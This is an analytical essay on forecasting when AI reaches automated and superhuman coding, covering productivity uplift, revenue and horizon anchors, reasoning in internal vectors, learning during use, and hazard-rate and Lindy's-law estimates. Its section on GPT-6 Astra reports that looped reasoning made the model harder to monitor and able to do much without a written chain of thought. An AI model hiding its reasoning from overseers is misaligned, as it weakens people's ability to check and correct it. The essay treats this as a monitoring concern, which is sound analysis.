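Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week and spends 20 of them coding. AI now writes three-quarters of the lines, but they are the easier ones, which used to take 10 of the 20 hours. Instructing the AI and reviewing its code takes 5 hours. The same work now takes 35 hours instead of 40, so the engineer's uplift across the whole job is about 1.14.

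The effect on research is smaller still, because research also needs computing power. METR's July note uses a formula from Greenblatt in which research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. An uplift of 1.14 in labour then makes research only 8% faster, which a company could easily fail to notice. If coding took no time, the engineer would finish the week's work in 20 hours, and research would be 46% faster.

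Google's finding is therefore compatible with a moderate coding uplift but hard to reconcile with a large one. Anthropic's uplift seems to be larger. By the same formula, the 1.7-fold acceleration in overall progress that Lifland and colleagues inferred for Anthropic in November requires a labour uplift of about 2.6. Kokotajlo's curve gives a coding uplift of 2.3 for October, so his August estimate may have been too low for Anthropic. The date of the milestone depends on the first company to reach it, so slow progress at Google doesn't rule out an early date, though it is evidence against assuming that every leading company has Anthropic's uplift.

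Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more bullish in an interview published on 29 November. The News International reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

Both statements can be true. Because software gets harder to improve, AI could be supplying much of the extra research effort a lab needs just to keep its old pace. AI's contribution may also have grown since Google collected the data for its October report. But Kavukcuoglu gave no figure for the speed-up, and more frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster progress, so the October finding is better evidence for a forecast.

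### Revenue as a measure of capability

The revenue anchor uses what customers pay for AI as a sign of how much useful work it can do. The AI Futures Project relates the leading AI developer's annualized revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, so

revenue = present revenue × 10^(gain in ECI points / 15)

The forecasters then guess how much a company would be earning when it first had an automated coder, and find the index score at which the curve reaches that amount. In August 2026 the index stood at 161 and was rising by 15 points a year, which corresponds to tenfold revenue growth a year. Anthropic's revenue had grown at that rate for several years. The forecasters expected the growth to slow soon, and their median estimates of current growth were between fivefold and sevenfold a year.

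If the required revenue is 30 times today's, reaching it takes 18 months at tenfold growth a year and 23 months at sixfold. If it is 100 times today's, reaching it takes 24 and 31 months. Nobody has a good way to choose between 30 and 100, because no company has had an automated coder. A company might also keep such a system for its own research and earn little from it at first.

Because the forecast uses the index instead of the calendar, it can respond to changes in the pace of AI progress. If data centres grew more slowly and the index gained only 10 points a year, the formula would give 4.6-fold revenue growth instead of tenfold. If AI sped up its own development, revenue would rise faster.

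But revenue also changes for reasons unrelated to capability. The project names two: the share of computing power that a company uses to serve customers, and the profit margin on that service. If a company with unmet demand doubled the computing power it gave to customers, it could double its sales with the same models. Under the formula, this would count as a gain of 4.5 points, or more than three months of progress.

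Anthropic's growth in 2026 shows how large such departures can be. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* put the annualized rate at 8,400%, or 85-fold, which no company could sustain for long. If revenue grows tenfold for every 15 points on the index, growth that fast would require the index to rise by 29 points a year, nearly twice its actual rate. Some of the difference may come from AI becoming reliable enough for many customers at about the same time, which a smooth exponential can't represent. Revenue is easier to measure than uplift but is weaker evidence about coding, and the project gives uplift the most weight of the three anchors.

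### Whether the three anchors are independent

With Kokotajlo's parameters, the horizon, uplift and revenue anchors give nearly the same date for the automated coder. He had guessed the parameters without working out the dates they implied, so he was struck that the anchors agreed "independently" and took this as a reason to be slightly more confident.

The agreement among the three forecasts is some evidence for them, because the measurements are mostly separate. METR's test tasks, engineers' reports of their own speed and a company's sales have different sources of error, and extrapolating any of the three could have given a date decades away.

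The parameters are much less independent, because one person chose all of them. Each anchor has at least one input with little data behind it, such as the required horizon, the doubling time of the added speed or the revenue at the milestone. In the uplift table, defensible choices give waits from 15 to 50 months. Someone who already expects an automated coder in about two years can easily pick mid-range values that produce that answer, even without calculating. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The forecasters tried not to look at results while choosing parameters, but Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before setting his uplift values.

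The same model also converts each anchor into a date, using one schedule for computing power and staff. If that schedule is too optimistic, all three dates are too early, so their agreement doesn't show that the schedule is right.

Averaging three estimates reduces error less when their errors are positively correlated. If the errors are equally large and any two have correlation *r*, the typical error of the average is √((1 + 2*r*)/3) times that of a single estimate. Averaging cuts the error by 42% with no correlation, but by only 11% with a correlation of 0.7, a value used here for illustration. On that basis, Kokotajlo's small increase in confidence is reasonable, but a large one would not be. The project's method is more cautious than averaging. It mixes the anchors' distributions using the weights each forecaster chose, so agreement between the medians doesn't remove the uncertainty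 within each method.

Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same three anchors, yet their overall medians were more than two years apart. This suggests that who sets the parameters matters more than which anchor they use. A fairer test of whether the methods agree would have different people set the parameters for each method without seeing one another's answers.

New data will test the uplift trend sooner. Under Kokotajlo's values, uplift would reach 3x in January 2027 and 5x in June 2027. With a doubling time of 10 months, it would be only 3x by then. Anthropic could distinguish between these two forecasts by asking the same employees the same question every few months and checking some of their answers against timed work.

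## Two candidate breakthroughs, reasoning without text and learning during use

Kokotajlo's uplift curve, like the other trends, extends the average pace of past progress into the future. This assumes that new methods will keep arriving about as often as before and will help about as much. A forecaster who expects a bigger advance has to say what the new method would be and which part of the forecast it would change.

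Two candidates come up often. With neuralese, a model reasons in its internal vectors of numbers instead of in text. With online learning, a model keeps updating its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or a lasting memory while people use it.

### What a model passes from one step to the next

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it turns the latest token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, which its layers modify one after another. The model uses the final vector to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then picks a token, which is the input to the first layer at the next step.

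Reasoning models use this loop to write down intermediate results before they answer, in text that researchers call a chain of thought. A model can also use the vectors it computed for earlier tokens, but information from those vectors can only move up through the layers. A result that first appears in the last layer can return to the first layer only as a token.

*AI 2027* puts the most information a token can carry at 16.6 bits, which is log₂(100,000) for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. That is about the size of a single number in the vector. A vector of 4,096 numbers, each 16 bits, can hold 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much as a token.

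Suppose a problem takes 1,000 operations that must happen in order, and a model has 100 layers that each do one of them. The model needs ten passes, with nine tokens carrying results from the end of one pass to the start of the next. Those tokens hold at most 150 bits, while nine vectors used in their place could hold about 590,000. These are upper limits, and the practical gain could be far smaller. A model would have to learn to use the extra capacity, a model that reasons in text can always write more tokens, and many reasoning steps need only a few words each.

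*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) distinguishes two ways to reuse the vectors. A model can feed its final vector back along the sequence in place of the next token, or it can send a vector through the same layers several times before it picks a token, which researchers call looping or recurrent depth. Looping makes each pass longer but doesn't widen the narrow channel between passes. If the model in the example ran all its layers twice per pass, it would need five passes instead of ten, but the results would still travel between them as tokens.

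### Why feeding vectors back slows training

In pre-training, a model learns to predict text that already exists, so the computer can give it all the correct inputs and compute all the predictions at once. If each step also needed the final vector from the step before, the computer would have to process the words in order. In *AI 2027*'s example sentence, "This is an example", it would have to finish with "This" before starting on "is". A passage of 1,000 tokens would take 1,000 passes in sequence instead of one. Each pass would be much smaller, so the total arithmetic would not grow a thousandfold, but the chips would be badly underused.

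The penalty is smaller in reinforcement learning, where the model generates its attempts one token at a time anyway. This is one reason to expect neuralese to become more attractive as companies devote a larger share of training to later stages, as *AI 2027* predicts.

Looping mostly avoids the problem. All the tokens of a known passage can go through the first loop together, then all of them through the second, much as they would go through successive layers in a deeper ordinary model. A company could therefore adopt looping without giving up parallel training.

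### Results against written reasoning

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, the best-known system that feeds vectors back along the sequence. Hao and colleagues first trained GPT-2 on problems with written solutions. Then they replaced the first written step with vectors, then the first two, and so on until no written reasoning remained. They also trained a version on the same schedule, but removed the steps without replacing them.

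| Task | Written reasoning | Vectors | Same schedule, no vectors | Trained on answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8k) | 42.9% | 34.1% | 21.6% | 16.5% |
| Simple logic (ProntoQA) | 98.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 93.8% |
| Logic that needs search (ProsQA) | 77.5% | 97.0% | 95.5% | 76.7% |

Most of the large gain in the last row came from the training schedule, since the version without vectors did almost as well. In mathematics the vectors clearly helped, though they still did worse than written reasoning.

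Written reasoning also used more steps in mathematics, about 25 tokens per problem against 8 for Coconut. When Hao and colleagues trained models to write out only part of their reasoning, accuracy fell quickly, so vectors did better when both methods had few steps. This is the experiment's closest comparison at equal compute, but it excludes training, which required *n* + 1 sequential passes for *n* vectors.

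The vectors did let the model reason without committing to its first choice, an ability that text lacks. On one search problem, the model gave the highest probability, 0.33, to one branch after the first vector. After the second, it gave 0.87 to a concept from a different branch. A model that had written down its first choice would probably have been stuck with it. But Coconut learned this only with written solutions as a guide. Without the gradual schedule, it scored 14.4% in mathematics, no better than a model trained on answers alone. Coconut is therefore weak evidence that models can discover useful forms of reasoning that people have never written down.

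Later methods are designed to keep some of this flexibility with less retraining. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) describes Soft Thinking, which feeds a mixture of token vectors, weighted by their probabilities, back into the model. If the model assigns a 60% probability to "left" and 40% to "right", the next input is 0.6 times the vector for "left" plus 0.4 times the vector for "right". In SoftCoT, a small assistant model produces vectors that guide the main model, and only the connection between the two needs training.

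Researchers have applied looping to larger models. According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), the 3.5-billion-parameter model Huginn could run up to 50 loops per token, using as much computing power as a model with 50 billion parameters. Extra loops improved its reasoning scores. But each loop delays the next token and, in standard implementations, increases the memory the model needs. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) also describes the scaling from extra loops as unreliable, especially in a family of looped models called Ouro.

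In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) made the cleanest comparison of looped and ordinary models at equal training compute. They trained 116 small models and found that running a block of layers *r* times was worth about *r*^0.46 separate blocks. Four loops were therefore worth 1.9 blocks but took as much compute as four. A looped model with 410 million parameters predicted text as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as an ordinary one with a billion. A better connection between loops raised the exponent to 0.65, making four loops worth about 2.5 blocks. They found no consistent difference between looped and ordinary models on mathematics and reasoning tasks.

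The most encouraging published result comes from LOTUS, a looped model with 3 billion parameters. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) reports that LOTUS matched the accuracy of written reasoning. It finished its reasoning 2.5 times as fast as a version that wrote short mathematical expressions, and 6.9 times as fast as one that wrote full sentences. Earlier methods had fallen further behind written reasoning as models grew. The result is evidence that reasoning without text can save time at this size, but not that it can solve harder problems. It also doesn't show that LOTUS uses less computing power, because a chip can do more work in parallel without taking longer.

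### Recurrence in GPT-6 Astra

In April 2025, *AI 2027* stated that, as far as its authors knew, no leading company used neuralese in its best models. That may have begun to change. On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique improved the performance of OpenAI's Astra model but made it reveal less of its thinking. In *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) reports that the technique was recurrent depth and that the claim came from one anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development.

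Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not deny it, but replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Depth here means how many sequential operations a model can do before it has to output a token. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a standard way to measure this, so that companies can disclose it. If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra can do at most twice as many sequential operations between tokens as GPT-4, a model from 2023, and would still have to write out much of its reasoning on hard problems.

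Astra's behaviour suggests that it can nevertheless do a lot without writing. *astra is hard to monitor* reports that Astra completes tasks with no chain of thought much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that OpenAI's safety report confirms this. In *What Did Astra See?*, Eam and Skye (2026) gave Astra the colour values of a small picture as a list of numbers, without its width or height. Astra guessed that the picture was a playing card, probably the jack of spades, without using a tool to display it. It did so again when they changed the width to 94 pixels, so it had not just assumed a round number. But banning tools doesn't rule out hidden written reasoning, and a larger or better-trained model might do the same without any looping.

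The effect on coding looks modest so far. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, treats the looping as a rumour and compares Astra's scores with those of other models. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of logic puzzles, Astra scored 99.9%, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On an independent index of coding tasks, it was among the best models but not far ahead. Even if the rumour is true, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the looping contributed to either result.

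So one leading model probably uses looping to a limited degree. The reports do not describe a model that passes vectors from token to token in place of its written reasoning, the change *AI 2027* depicted.

### Learning that outlasts the conversation

An ordinary language model's weights stay fixed once training ends. The model can still adapt during a conversation, because the earlier text is part of its input, but it loses that adaptation when the conversation ends. A longer context window lets the model take in more text at once, which postpones the loss. Saved notes let a later session start from a summary.

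Dwarkesh Patel (2025), host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, argues that notes are a poor substitute for practice. He compares them to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, then giving written advice to the next student, who has never played. Patel also found that the coding agent Claude Code often reversed an improvement that had been hard to find, because the summary of the session left out the reason for the improvement.

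Online learning would store the lesson in a form other than text. Three versions differ in what they change:

| Method | What changes | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Test-time training | Some weights, adjusted as the model reads its current input | Usually until the input ends |
| Learned memory | A store of vectors that the model learns to write to and read from | As long as the company keeps the store |
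| Lasting weight updates | The weights themselves, through further training on recent work | Until later training overwrites it |

In test-time training, the model predicts each part of the input before reading it, and an algorithm adjusts some of the weights to reduce the error. By the time the model answers, its weights have adapted to that input. This counts as online learning in a useful sense only if some of the weight changes carry over to the next task.

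These methods can store far more information than notes can. A summary of 2,000 tokens holds at most about 33,000 bits. If a company changes one billion of a model's trillion weights, at 16 bits each, the update can hold 16 billion bits. As with neuralese, these figures are only upper limits, and the model still has to extract the right lesson from its experience.

Greenblatt, replying to Patel, thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning could imitate this process. Current models are worse than people at judging their own work and need many more examples to learn from. He regards both as differences of degree, and both are improving. He thought that for software engineering in June 2025, other weaknesses usually held AI back more than its inability to learn on the job.

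### Forgetting and the cost of separate weights

New training can damage old skills because a model uses the same weights for many tasks. For example, a tiny model might have two weights, *a* and *b*. On task A it outputs *a*, and the right answer is 1. On task B it outputs *a* + *b*, and the right answer is 0. Training on task A has left the weights at *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so the model gets A right and B wrong.

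The usual training method corrects task B by lowering both weights equally, and stops at *a* = 0.5 and *b* = −0.5. Task B is now right, but the output on task A has fallen from 1 to 0.5. Weights of *a* = 1 and *b* = −1 would solve both tasks, but the new training had no examples of task A to keep *a* at 1.

Developers can mix old examples into each update, but then each update takes more compute. They can also restrict how far the weights move, which protects old skills but limits new learning. Developers would face these trade-offs daily if a system learned from each day's work.

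The other obstacle is serving many users with different weights. Suppose a model takes up a terabyte of memory. If 1,000 customers each had a full version, the company would need 1,000 terabytes. It would also lose the efficiency of reading the weights from memory once to process many customers' requests together. If each customer instead had an add-on a thousandth the size of the model, the company would need two terabytes, one for the shared model and one for all the add-ons.

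This second cost matters much less for superhuman coding than for AI products in general. To automate its own programming, an AI company needs only one set of updated weights, trained on its own code and projects, which thousands of copies can share. The copies could also, as Patel points out, pool what they learn, which human employees can do only by talking and writing.

Actual progress is harder to judge. In a 2025 prediction collected by jessicata, a forecaster called Testingthewaters gave about a 75% chance that by February 2026 this research would produce a small model as capable as GPT-4 that constantly updated its weights and had effectively no context limit. Before the deadline, the forecaster named a paper on test-time training as the closest match, but was unsure whether the method would work at GPT-4's level.

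It is unclear whether any leading model of late 2026 changes its weights during use. Outsiders would find it hard to tell, because if a company retrained its model on recent work every week, the new versions would look like ordinary updates. Online learning begins similarly in *AI 2027*, with new weights every day. Patel also expects companies to release crude versions of online learning long before a model learns as well as a person does.

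### Four ways to change the forecast

A breakthrough could bring superhuman coding closer in several ways, each with a different effect on the date. Kokotajlo's August 2026 example is a convenient baseline. In it, the added speed doubles every 5 months, so uplift goes from 2x to the required 20x in 21 months.

| Effect of the breakthrough | Example | Wait for an automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| One-time jump in capability | The added speed doubles at once | 16 months |
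| Faster trend | Each doubling takes 4 months instead of 5 | 17 months |
| Removal of a gap that would have stopped the trend | Uplift would otherwise have stuck at 10x | 21 months, if the breakthrough comes in time |
| Lower requirement | An uplift of 10x is enough | 16 months |

The first two differ in how much their timing matters. If the jump comes after 10 months, the wait is still 16 months, but if the trend speeds up only after 10 months, the wait is 19 months because the faster rate applies to just over half the distance.

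A breakthrough that removes a gap can't make the automated coder arrive sooner than 21 months. In the example, the trend would reach 10x at 16 months. If the breakthrough came before then, progress would continue as if the gap had never existed. If it came at 30 months, the automated coder would arrive at 35. A forecaster who already assumed an unbroken trend should therefore not move the date earlier for such a breakthrough, but should add probability to the later years because it might come late.

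Neuralese is best treated as a one-time jump. LOTUS reasoned faster without becoming more accurate, and a company could use the time saved for more reasoning or for running more copies. That would help more with the superhuman coder's strict speed and cost requirements than with the automated coder's weaker ones. There is less reason to expect neuralese to speed up the trend. Schwethelm and colleagues found that models with four loops trailed ordinary ones by about the same margin at every budget, including one about 20 times as large as the biggest in their main experiment. If looping improved the trend, that margin should have shrunk as the budget grew. But they tested only early training on small models, so reinforcement learning with fed-back vectors could still give a different result. Neuralese also seems unlikely to remove a gap, because models can already reason for longer by writing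 more.

Online learning is best treated as closing a gap between METR's tasks and real work. METR's tasks are self-contained, so a model can do well on them without learning a company's codebase, its unwritten standards or a project's history. If lacking this knowledge is what keeps time horizons on real work so far below those METR measures, the measured trend could continue while progress towards replacing engineers stalled.

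Learning during use could also lower the time horizon required for superhuman coding, because an AI that can learn a project on the job doesn't need every relevant skill on the first day. In Lifland's exponential example from April 2025, cutting the required horizon from ten years to one removes 3.3 doublings, or about 15 months. The horizon could grow faster too if every copy's experience improves the weights that all copies share, but each update would have to add more than it erases. Patel expects a large jump in the value of models once AI can learn continuously, though crude early versions would spread that jump over several releases.

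Online learning might also come too late to affect when AI reaches superhuman coding. Replying to Patel, an *AI 2027* co-author expected a superhuman coder around early 2028 and gave even odds of flexible online learning by the end of that year, because automated coding would speed up research enough to bring such advances forward. On that view, online learning is a result of superhuman coding and belongs in a forecast of takeoff.

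### Counting the same advance twice

Trends already include the effects of past breakthroughs. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki recalls that OpenAI saw its first convincing results on training reasoning models in mid-2023, more than a year before it released one. Reasoning models have contributed to the rapid growth since 2024 in the time horizons METR measures. Anyone who extrapolates that growth is already assuming that advances of similar value will continue.

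Suppose the time horizon doubled six times in two years, and one large advance accounted for two of those doublings. Extending the trend for two more years gives another six doublings, which already include two from another advance of that size. A forecaster who expects one such advance should therefore still predict six. Adding two more for it gives eight, which at four months per doubling makes the forecast eight months too early.

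If past advances contributed *p* doublings to the trend and the forecaster expects *f* from new ones over an equally long period, the forecast should change by *f* − *p*. In the example, two new advances of the old size would add two doublings to the forecast, and a single advance 1.5 times as large would add one. If no large advance came, the forecaster would have to subtract two doublings, which would move the date later. Only advances that are larger or more frequent than usual should move the date earlier.

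The correction depends on which trend the forecaster extends. On METR's revised suite, the doubling time since 2024 is less than half the doubling time since 2019. If reasoning models caused much of that difference, the faster trend will continue only if a comparable advance arrives every couple of years. Adding a boost from neuralese is therefore easier to justify for the slower trend than for the faster one. If Astra uses recurrence, trends that include its results already include part of the benefit.

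Online learning raises a different risk, because tests that don't reward learning on the job give little sign of how much it would help. The forecaster may count the obstacle twice. Lifland's long required horizon already allows for METR's testers not knowing the project. If a forecaster keeps that requirement and adds a separate delay until AI can learn a company's projects, the two adjustments partly cover the same missing knowledge.

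## Spreading the probability of a breakthrough over the years

A forecaster who gives a breakthrough a 40% chance also has to say by when. If the 40% covers the next three years, the breakthrough could bring superhuman coding noticeably closer, but if it covers the next thirty, most of that probability probably falls too late to matter. In Kokotajlo's example from August 2026, the existing trend reaches an automated coder in 21 months, so only a breakthrough that takes effect before then can change the date.

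### From a yearly rate to a probability by date

Forecasters can put dates on a breakthrough with a hazard rate, the chance that it happens in the next period if it has not happened yet. Suppose the rate is *h* per year. Divide each year into *n* short periods, with a chance of *h*/*n* in each. The chance of going *t* years without a breakthrough is then (1 − *h*/*n*)^(*nt*), which approaches e^(−*ht*) as the periods get shorter. The chance of a breakthrough by year *t* is the remainder:

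*P*(*t*) = 1 − e^(−*ht*)

A rate of 5% a year gives about a 14% chance of a breakthrough within 3 years and a 39% chance within 10. Adding up the years would give 15% and 50%, which is too high because the first breakthrough can come in the tenth year only if nine years have passed without one. The chance reaches one half after (ln 2)/*h* years, or about 14 years at this rate. Conversely, a 20% chance over ten years corresponds to a rate of 2.2% a year.

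If the rate is constant, the chance of a breakthrough in the next three years doesn't depend on how long we have already waited, so it is still 14% after five years without one. If the rate changes over time, the area under its curve replaces *ht*, as Ord explains in *The Lindy Effect* (2023). For example, a rate of 3% a year for three years and 8% a year for the next seven gives an area of 0.09 + 0.56 = 0.65, which means a 48% chance over ten years.

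### Counting past advances

The most direct way to choose a rate is to count how often comparable advances have happened. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, lists the major advances that led to today's language models. They are neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (an early layered network) in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer (the network design behind almost all current language models) in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024.

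Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, derive a formula for turning such a count into a probability. If *S* advances have happened in the *T* years since the first of them, the chance of at least one more in the next *t* years is

1 − (1 + *t*/*T*)^(−*S*)

The first advance only marks where the period begins, so it gives no evidence about the rate. Sevilla and Erdil replace it with one imaginary advance, which lets the formula work even when the list has a single entry. Unlike the older rule from the mathematician Laplace, the formula gives the same answer whether the forecaster counts time in months or decades. In their example of a region with no earthquakes for ten years, Laplace's rule gives a 67% chance of another decade without one if a seismologist counts in decades, but 52% if they count in years.

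Applied to Alexander's list at the end of 2026, the formula gives these chances:

| Advances counted | *S* | *T* (years) | Another within 3 years | Another within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, 2022 and 2024 | 3 | 9 | 58% | 89% |
| 2010, 2017, 2022 and 2024 | 4 | 16 | 50% | 86% |
| 2010 and 2017 | 2 | 16 | 29% | 62% |
| 2017 only | 1 | 9 | 25% | 53% |
| 1967 and all later ones | 5 | 59 | 22% | 54% |
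| 2010 only | 1 | 16 | 16% | 38% |

The highest three-year figure is more than three times the lowest, even though every row uses the same history. The rows differ in how large an advance must be to count and how far back the count goes.

The size of advance counted as a breakthrough should match what the forecaster wants to predict. Existing trends already allow for more advances the size of reasoning models, so a forecaster interested in a breakthrough that would beat the trend should use the rows with few, large advances, which give probabilities of 16% to 29%.

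Choosing how far back to count is harder. Alexander's list has four entries since 2010 and none in the 43 years before that. Progress may have sped up, but people also remember recent advances in more detail. The list also leaves out backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, which became popular in the 1980s. A list written in 2050 might have just one entry for 2017 to 2024.

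### Starting from how long such things usually take

Counting past cases can't give a useful probability for an event that has never happened. Tom Davidson faced this problem before he built his takeoff model, in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy on when researchers would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). The report defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as any human. Davidson treats each year of research as a trial that could have succeeded. By 2020 there had been 64 failures, counting from the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, usually taken as the start of the field.

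Laplace's rule puts the chance of success at 1/66 for the next year and at about 20% for the 16 years to 2036. But the rule also implies that researchers in 1956 had a 50% chance of succeeding within one year and a 91% chance within ten. Anyone who knows how long ambitious research usually takes would have given much lower figures.

Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the chance on the first trial, 1/*m*. After *n* failures, the chance on the next trial is

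1/(*n* + *m*)

The chance of failing on each of the next *k* trials is a product in which almost everything cancels:

(*n*+*m*−1)/(*n*+*m*) × (*n*+*m*)/(*n*+*m*+1) × … = (*n*+*m*−1)/(*n*+*m*+*k*−1)

The chance of at least one success is therefore *k*/(*k* + *n* + *m* − 1). With Davidson's central value of *m* = 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/(16 + 64 + 299), or 4%. Davidson calls the result a semi-informative prior because it uses some background knowledge about the difficulty of such projects but ignores how close AI seems to be.

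The background knowledge comes from reference classes, groups of past cases that resemble the one in question.

| Reference class | First-year chance it suggests |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | 1/300 on a conservative reading, 1/50 on an optimistic one |
| High-impact technologies that research fields were pursuing in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter reading |
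| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 |

Davidson found the first class the most relevant and the last the least relevant, although the last has the best data. He considers all four arguments weak. The choice still matters more than any other input, since a first-year chance of 1/50 gives a 12% probability by 2036, while 1/1,000 gives 1.5%.

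A forecaster can use the same formula for a breakthrough, starting the count at the last one. Suppose the reference classes suggest that an advance as large as the transformer has an even chance of coming within ten years of the one before. Half the probability falls within the first *m* − 1 trials, here ten years, so *m* is 11. After nine years without such an advance, the chance in the next year is 1/20, or 5%. Over three years it is 3/22, or 14%, the same as with a constant rate of 5%. Over ten years it is 10/29, or 34%, which is below the 39% for the constant rate because each year without an advance lowers the estimate. If it took 30 years to reach an even chance, the three-year figure would fall to 7%.

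### Trials in researchers or computing power

A year of AI research in 2026 involves far more people and computers than a year in 1960, so Davidson's Open Philanthropy report also counts trials in other units. One is a 1% increase in the field's total researcher-years to date. Defining a trial as a percentage assumes that progress gets harder, because each trial requires more work than the last.

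Davidson sets the chance per trial so that counting trials gives the same answer as counting calendar years for a field whose total effort grows by 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930. He estimates that AI research was growing by about 11% a year. A year of AI research then contains about 10.5 trials, compared with 4.2 in an ordinary field, so it counts as 2.5 ordinary years. The 64 years of failure become 159 ordinary years, and the 16 years to 2036 become 40. The chance of AGI by 2036 rises to 40/(40 + 159 + 299), or 8%.

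The other way to define a trial is as a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest training run. This gives a central estimate of 15%, because falling prices and rising budgets would fit many trials into the years to 2036. Part of the rise comes from a different assumption that failures before about 2000 are weak evidence, because nobody could afford enough computing power to match a brain.

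The method leaves out evidence that many forecasters consider the best they have, such as a promising result on reasoning without text or the fact that several companies are working on learning during use. Davidson acknowledges that the method spreads probability fairly evenly and can't represent a belief that success will probably come between 2050 and 2070. It is most useful as a starting rate, which the forecaster can raise or lower based on current research.

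### Lindy's law

In 2026 Alexander used a simpler rule that needs only one number, the time since the last comparable advance. Lindy's law holds that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on. If the last advance was *a* years ago, the chance of another within *t* years is

*t*/(*t* + *a*)

The transformer was nine years old, so Scott Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, gives a 25% chance (3/12) of an equally large advance within three years, and 50% within nine. Deep learning was sixteen years old, so by the same method the chance of an advance on that scale reaches 25% in a little over five years. Alexander argues that even people who think AGI is far away because it needs a new paradigm should therefore give a 25% chance to getting that paradigm in three to five years, which is about when believers in language models expect AGI.

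A constant rate with the same nine-year median would be 7.7% a year. Under Lindy's law, the rate is 1/(*t* + *a*), which starts above 7.7% and then falls.

| | Lindy's law, *a* = 9 | Constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rate now | 11% a year | 7.7% a year |
| Rate after nine more years without an advance | 5.6% a year | 7.7% a year |
| Time until the chance reaches 25% | 3 years | 3.7 years |
| Time until it reaches 50% | 9 years | 9 years |
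| Time until it reaches 90% | 81 years | 30 years |

The two give nearly the same probabilities over the next decade but very different ones for the distant future. For a forecast of superhuman coding, the choice between them matters much less than the choice of *a*. Someone who considered the reasoning models of 2024 a comparable advance would set *a* to 2 and get a 60% probability of a breakthrough within three years.

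Alexander defends the rule in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* with the example of a geyser. If the geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, it would be a remarkable coincidence for a visitor to walk past in the final hour before the next eruption. If it last erupted ten minutes ago, another eruption within the hour is likely. A visitor who knows only the time since the last eruption should assume that the wait is about half over.

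The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott made this argument famous, and *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves 2008) shows what is wrong with it. People who look at many things at random moments will catch half of those things in the first half of their lifespans, but the ones they catch early are mostly young. Once an observer knows a particular thing's age, the estimate of its remaining life should depend on how long things of that kind usually last.

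To test the point, Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs in 1999 and offered Gott a $1,000 bet on each of the six that were over ten. Caves would win if the dog died before reaching twice its current age, and Gott would get two-to-one odds. Under Gott's rule, each dog had an even chance of living that long, which would have made the bets very favorable to Gott, but he declined them. All six dogs had died by mid-2008. Caves concludes that the rule is reasonable only for things with no identifiable time scale.

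AI research has some time scales, such as the weeks it takes to test an idea on a small model and the year or two between generations of chips. None of them limits the gap between breakthroughs the way a dog's lifespan limits its age, so Caves's objection is weaker here than it is for dogs. But the objection still shows that the rule doesn't follow from ignorance alone, and that a forecaster who uses the rule is making an assumption about how breakthroughs arrive.

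Ord points out that Lindy's law would be justified if breakthroughs arrived at a constant but unknown rate. For example, suppose the rate is equally likely to be 2% or 20% a year, for an average of 11%. After five years without a breakthrough, the chance that the true rate is 20% falls from 50% to 29%, because such a long wait would be unusual at that rate. The average falls to 7.2% because the forecaster has learned that research was probably less productive than it seemed, even though its productivity hasn't changed. At the outset, this pair of rates gives a 25% chance of a breakthrough within three years and 52% within ten, almost the same as Lindy's law with *a* = 9.

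To get the law itself, Ord treats every rate between zero and some maximum *K* as equally likely. The chance of going *t* years without a breakthrough is the average of e^(−*kt*) over all those rates *k*, which is (1 − e^(−*Kt*))/(*Kt*). When *Kt* is large, this is close to 1/(*Kt*). After *a* years of waiting, the chance of waiting at least *t* more is therefore

[1/(*K*(*a* + *t*))] ÷ [1/(*Ka*)] = *a*/(*a* + *t*)

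and the chance of a breakthrough in that time is *t*/(*t* + *a*).

The maximum rate, *K*, can be ignored only if it is high enough. With *K* at 50% a year, the exact formula gives a 24% chance of a breakthrough in the next three years after nine years of waiting, close to Alexander's 25%. With *K* at 10% a year, it gives 12%. Alexander's figure therefore suits a forecaster who in 2017 would have considered a rate of one large breakthrough every two years entirely possible.

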